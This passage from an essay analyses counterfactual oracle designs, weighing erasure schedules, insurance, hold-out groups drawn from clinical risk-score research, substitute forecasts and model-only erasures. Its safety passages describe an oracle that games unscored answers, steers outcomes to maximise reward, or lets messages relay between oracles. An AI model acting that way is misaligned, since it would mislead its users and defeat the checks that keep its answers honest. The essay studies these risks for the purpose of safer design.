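The managers could keep erasures short by asking for an estimate of a long-range outcome instead of the outcome itself. For example, they could ask for the company's share price in one year, which reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years. An erasure would then last only a year. But the price would include the investors' mistakes. Investors who expect the forecasts to return next January would also price the company on that basis, so the price would be a poor guide to the value of a company that had to go without forecasts for a decade.

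Short horizons also leave less time for a hostile AI to appear in the predicted world. A participant in the thread considered using only short-range oracles, and never using one while another's prediction was still running, to stop such an AI from relaying messages back through a chain of oracles. But the participant thought that the whole world would have to cooperate, and that people today would be safe only if people in the future also kept to the rule, even though longer or overlapping ranges would give those future people more power.

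The main drawback is for planners, because a flood forecast for next year comes too late if a levee takes three years to build. The actual world also keeps drifting just as fast from a world that never had an oracle. A fresh start only keeps that drift from showing up as a large error in any one answer.

### A pause after each erasure

The thread's other proposal was to pause all oracle use until the erased question's horizon has passed. This prevents the relay by turning a single erasure into a joint one, but the joint erasure widens the company's ten-year gap.

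The participant who suggested the pause wanted to pay for it with "erasure insurance". Clients would pay a premium while they had answers and receive compensation when an erasure interrupted the service. The premium could be low because erasures are rare. Suppose a forecast is worth 1.8 a year to the company, and one random draw each January hides everyone's answers with a probability of 1%. With one-year questions, there are on average 99 years with answers for every year without, so the premium is about 0.018 a year. With ten-year questions every January, clients lose ten years of forecasts with each erasure, so the premium rises to about 0.18, a tenth of what the forecasts are worth.

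Separate draws would make the pause unworkable. If 1,000 companies asked one-year questions at different times of the year, and 1% of the answers were erased, there would be ten erasures a year. People would use oracles for about five weeks on average before the next one-year pause began, so they would have answers only 9% of the time.

With a shared draw, every client claims at once. An ordinary insurer can pay one client's claim out of the others' premiums, but this one would need about a century of premiums to cover a single erasure. The first erasure has an 18% chance of coming within 20 years, when the fund would hold at most about a fifth of what it owes. Even companies that were paid in full couldn't quickly hire the analysts they needed, because every company would be trying to hire them in the same month.

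A pause makes the erasure world less typical. Every company loses every forecast and insurers pay out enormous sums, whereas without a pause one company misses one forecast in an otherwise ordinary year. The oracle has to predict the year of the pause, including whatever people do with the insurance money.

The payouts could bring back self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose that insurers pay each company what readers gained from their last forecast, and that the scorer counts the payment as profit. Under the rule from the 26 companies, readers at first earn 7.8 instead of 6. After an erasure, the company receives 1.8 and records a profit of 7.8, which the oracle learns to predict. Readers of that forecast earn 8.88, so the next payout is 2.88, and the predictions climb towards 10.5. To prevent this, insurers should fix the payout in advance and the scorer should not count it as profit. Even then,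 the payout may lead a company to keep open a factory that it would otherwise have closed.

### More frequent erasures and planned breaks

People are more likely to keep the ability to work without answers if the answers often go missing. At an erasure rate of 10%, the company would lose its yearly forecast about once a decade, which gives its managers a reason to keep some analysts. The oracle would also learn faster, because it trains only on hidden answers. Rubi and Johannes point out that training this way is slow and expensive, and wastes some of what the oracle could have learned from the other answers.

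Frequent erasures also slow the drift, but only because people read fewer forecasts and the company gives up the profit those forecasts would have brought. If the managers read every forecast, the company's average profit grows to 13.8 times its starting value in ten years. If they have a 90% chance of reading each year's forecast, it grows to 10.9 times, and at 50% it grows to only 4 times.

The colonoscopy studies give reason to doubt that scattered erasures preserve skills. Unassisted work got measurably worse in Poland, but not in Norway, where the AI system had been removed completely. If that difference is real, an unbroken spell of several months without assistance may do more for people's skills than the same number of days spread over several years. However, neither study compared different patterns of breaks.

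Planned breaks from the oracle would let managers prepare. But the scored erasures have to stay random so that the oracle can't foresee which answers count. Nobody should therefore ask it questions during a planned break.

A company could also rotate the breaks, so that a tenth of its divisions plan without forecasts each year. If the divisions benefit equally from forecasts, this loses as much benefit as stopping completely one year in ten, about 0.18 a year. The analysts would have work every year, and the board would get used to approving some investments without a forecast. But the divisions planning without forecasts would hear about them from the others, so their results could not be used in place of results from an erasure.

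### A group that never receives answers

Hospitals meet a version of the oracle's problem when they update a risk score, a formula that estimates how likely a patient is to fall ill. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score for emergency hospital admissions. The score shows that a certain drug raises the risk, so doctors take patients off it, and fewer of those patients are admitted. If statisticians then compare the original prescriptions with the later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is, and a new score fitted to these data underestimates the danger.

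Repeatedly updating a risk model can make its scores swing back and forth. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Doctors treat in proportion to the score, with full treatment at 60%. The first score is 50%, and the treatment it leads to lowers the risk to 17%. The next score is 17%, so doctors treat the patient much less and the risk rises to 39%. The scores eventually settle at 30%, which is the patient's actual risk under the resulting treatment, but that treatment is milder than the untreated risk of 50% calls for.

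If the doctors already give full treatment at a score of 40%, the scores alternate indefinitely between 10% and 40%, and the patient's treatment alternates with them. Liley and colleagues prove that such oscillation occurs when the risk responds strongly enough to the score. They also show that a statistically better method of fitting the score can make predictions worse once doctors act on them.

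One solution is to hold out a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients as they would if there were no score, and statisticians fit the next score using only these patients' data. The new score estimates the risk under ordinary care, much as a counterfactual oracle estimates the outcome when nobody reads its answer.

#### How large the group should be

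A larger group yields a more accurate score for everyone else, but more patients have to go without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

total cost = c₀·n + c(n)·(N − n)

Here N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. The average cost per patient is c₀ without a score and c(n) with a score fitted to n patients. If c(n) falls towards a minimum c* as c* + b/n, the total is lowest at

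n = √(b·N / (c₀ − c*))

The best size therefore grows with the square root of the population. Four times as many patients need a group only twice as large.

The paper's main example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The example assumes that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest scores. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best group size is 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or 2.6% of the total, with 8,172 expected cases of pre-eclampsia among all the women. A method that assumes less about how accuracy improves with more data gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the expected number of cases hardly changes near the best size. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring towards a group that is too large, because the expected number of cases can rise much faster when the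 group is too small.

The paper gives two values for the rate of pre-eclampsia without a score, 2.35% and 2.2%. At 2.35%, we estimate that the 10,271 held-out women would have about 32 more cases than if they had received scores, and that the whole scheme would prevent about 1,230 cases compared with using no score. At 2.2%, the estimates are about 17 more cases and 630 prevented.

These numbers are only illustrative. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original patients' data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with group size. The paper is also inconsistent about aspirin, which leaves women with 63% of their risk according to the text but with 37% in the calculation.

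#### Who should go without

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holding no one out can be unethical, because everyone then receives worse scores. Under their assumptions, the loss from never updating the score, or from updating it on treated patients, grows at least in proportion to the population size N, but with a held-out group it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). They acknowledge that this argument fails where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable.

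*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing the hold-out group. A random sample represents the population best, but doctors would be withholding useful information from patients who had not agreed to it. Volunteers have agreed, but they differ from other patients, so the score may be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Choosing whole hospitals or regions gives everyone in one place the same care, but creates a "postcode lottery" in which care depends on where patients live. Chislett and colleagues favour random selection on statistical grounds, but warn that even consent may not justify holding someone out when missing a score could cause serious harm. Hold-out groups are not yet standard practice.

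Companies would probably agree to stay out if paid enough. But those that accepted the lowest payments would tend to be the ones that expected to gain least from forecasts, so they would be as unrepresentative as volunteer patients.

#### What a permanent group adds for an oracle

Medical groups can change at every update. If some companies stayed out permanently, they would supply long-run outcomes, which random erasures hardly ever do. Once the group had existed for ten years, it would produce a new ten-year outcome every January. Its members would also still have analysts and customer surveys, and other companies could learn from them after an erasure.

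The group's members never relied on forecasts, so the group is more like a world that split off when people first used the oracle than like the erasure world. Its results would therefore leave out the trouble other companies would have if the forecasts stopped.

But a permanent group makes the design less safe. If the oracle can recognise the group, it has no incentive to be accurate about other companies, because those answers earn no reward. Published answers can also affect the held-out companies' profits, so an oracle that sought to maximise its total reward across questions could use those answers to make the profits easier to predict. An ordinary hospital risk score doesn't pose this danger, because it is a fitted formula with no reward to pursue.

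#### Why the group still lives in the readers' world

Doctors who use a score every day may learn what it responds to and apply that knowledge to patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because a lasting change in doctors' habits can count as part of ordinary care. That is reasonable if the aim is to help doctors as they practise now, but then the care of patients without scores cannot show what care would be like if scores had never existed. Using separate doctors for patients with and without scores would reduce the scores' influence on the second group.

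Companies are harder to separate. A held-out company competes with companies that read forecasts, hires from the same pool of staff and sells to customers whose incomes depend on the readers' success. If a forecast leads to a new law, the company has to obey it too. If the readers' success makes its customers richer and so adds 3% a year to its profit, the company earns 8.1 after ten years instead of 6. If competition from the readers cuts its profit by 3% a year, it earns 4.4. The held-out group drifts as well, and nobody can tell from its records how much of the change came from other people's forecasts.

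Holding out an entire country would remove some of these influences. But countries trade with each other and differ for many reasons besides forecasts, so comparing two of them would be much less reliable than comparing thousands of randomly chosen patients.

### A simpler forecast in place of the missing one

To keep people from looking for another forecast after an erasure, Rubi and Johannes suggest giving them the answer of a simpler oracle that produces a fixed set of probabilities. The main oracle then predicts what would happen if people read the simple forecast instead of its own.

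The rule from the 26 companies shows what this does to the gap for the company that would earn 6 without a forecast.

| Simple forecast | Main oracle's answer | Profit when people read that answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 9.96 | 0.36 |

(Arithmetic from the rule in the experiment.)

The gap now comes only from people reading the main oracle's answer instead of the simple forecast. It shrinks as the simple forecast approaches 10.5, the value that would come true if published, so whoever sets the simple forecast decides how far the answer moves towards that self-fulfilling value. Rubi and Johannes warn that the main oracle must have no control over this choice. The simple forecast also shouldn't follow recent results, because readers have already influenced them. If it repeated last year's actual profit, the answers would rise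 year after year towards 10.5.

Over long periods, a substitute slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Suppose reading simple forecasts would raise the company's profit by 20% a year, while reading the main oracle's forecasts would raise it by 30%. After ten years, the actual profit would be 2.2 times the predicted profit, compared with 13.8 times without a substitute.

Designers could use real random draws to decide when people receive the substitute forecast, so the scorer could still check the main oracle's answers. The board would still get a forecast with every investment proposal, which would disrupt the company less than a missing answer. But people would sometimes act on a worse forecast. They may ignore it and look elsewhere if they know it is the substitute, or trust it too much if they don't, and people could die if that forecast is about a flood. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention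 a similar method in medicine, where held-out patients receive scores based on expert opinion and doctors don't know which patients these are.

Another option is to have the oracle predict a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers, as if this were a law of nature. The premise has to cover every oracle so that people have no reason to build a second one when they can't read the first. This world also resembles ours more than a world where oracles are impossible does. But no random draw can create a world where every oracle is unreadable, so no one could ever test the predictions. For the company, the gap would be as wide as under joint erasure.

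### Erasures that happen only in the oracle's model

Koen Holtman's design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* never erases answers in the real world. The oracle learns a model of how the world responds to what its screen shows. It then uses a version of this model in which people always see a blank screen. It picks the answer that best predicts what happens in that version, and shows that answer to people in the real world.

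The oracle has no incentive to steer its readers, because the quality of an answer depends only on the imagined world, where nobody reads it. A wide erasure is also easy under this design, since a model can leave every screen blank for as long as the question requires. The designers would have to include other oracles in the erasure, since people in the imagined world might otherwise consult one of those.

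The model has to learn how people react to a blank screen, but they never see one. Holtman treats real erasures as exploration, meaning that the system tries an action to learn its effects. If there are no real erasures, he suggests learning from occasions when people asked a different question, so the answer they read told them nothing about the current question.

Such occasions may mislead the model, because people don't choose their questions at random. Suppose only struggling companies ask about their own profits, and they would earn 4 without a forecast, while companies that ask about something else earn 8. From the records, the model could infer that a company without a profit forecast earns 8, twice what the company that asked would earn. The records also come from people who could have had a profit forecast whenever they wanted one, so the model can't learn from them what happens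 to a company that has relied on forecasts for years and then loses them all.

Rubi and Johannes also worry that training any oracle to predict an imagined world may favour a version of that world that is easy to predict over an accurate one, since nobody outside the oracle can check what happens there. Holtman's oracle would keep giving answers even if its model of the blank screen were badly wrong, and its users would have no forecasting record that could reveal the error.

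A few real erasures could reveal such errors on short questions. If the company's yearly profit has a standard deviation of 3.6, 64 independent erasures are enough to detect an average error of 0.9, half the gap in the experiment. At an erasure rate of 1%, that takes 6,400 questions, which many companies together could ask within a few years. For ten-year questions, this check would take far too long, so people would have to trust the model or compare it with a permanent group that gets no answers.

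| Remedy | Effect on drift | Effect on safety | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizons and a fresh start | Keeps the gap small for each question, but the actual world keeps moving | Leaves less time for a hostile AI to appear in the predicted world | No long-range forecasts, and some warnings come too late |
| Pause with erasure insurance | Widens the gap on long questions | Stops messages passing from oracle to oracle | Premiums, and everyone loses forecasts at once |
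| More frequent erasures and planned breaks | Slows drift and may reduce reliance | Gives the oracle more scored outcomes, if it can't foresee which answers count | People lose the benefit of forecasts more often |
| Permanent group without answers | Measures part of the gap, though readers influence the group too | The oracle may recognise which answers earn a reward | The group's members lose the benefit of forecasts |
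| Simpler forecast after an erasure | Narrows the gap and softens the shock | Depends on keeping the choice of substitute out of the oracle's control | People sometimes act on a worse forecast |
| Erasures only in the oracle's model | Leaves the gap as it is | Removes the incentive to steer readers, but no real outcome tests the answers | Errors about the unread world may go unnoticed |
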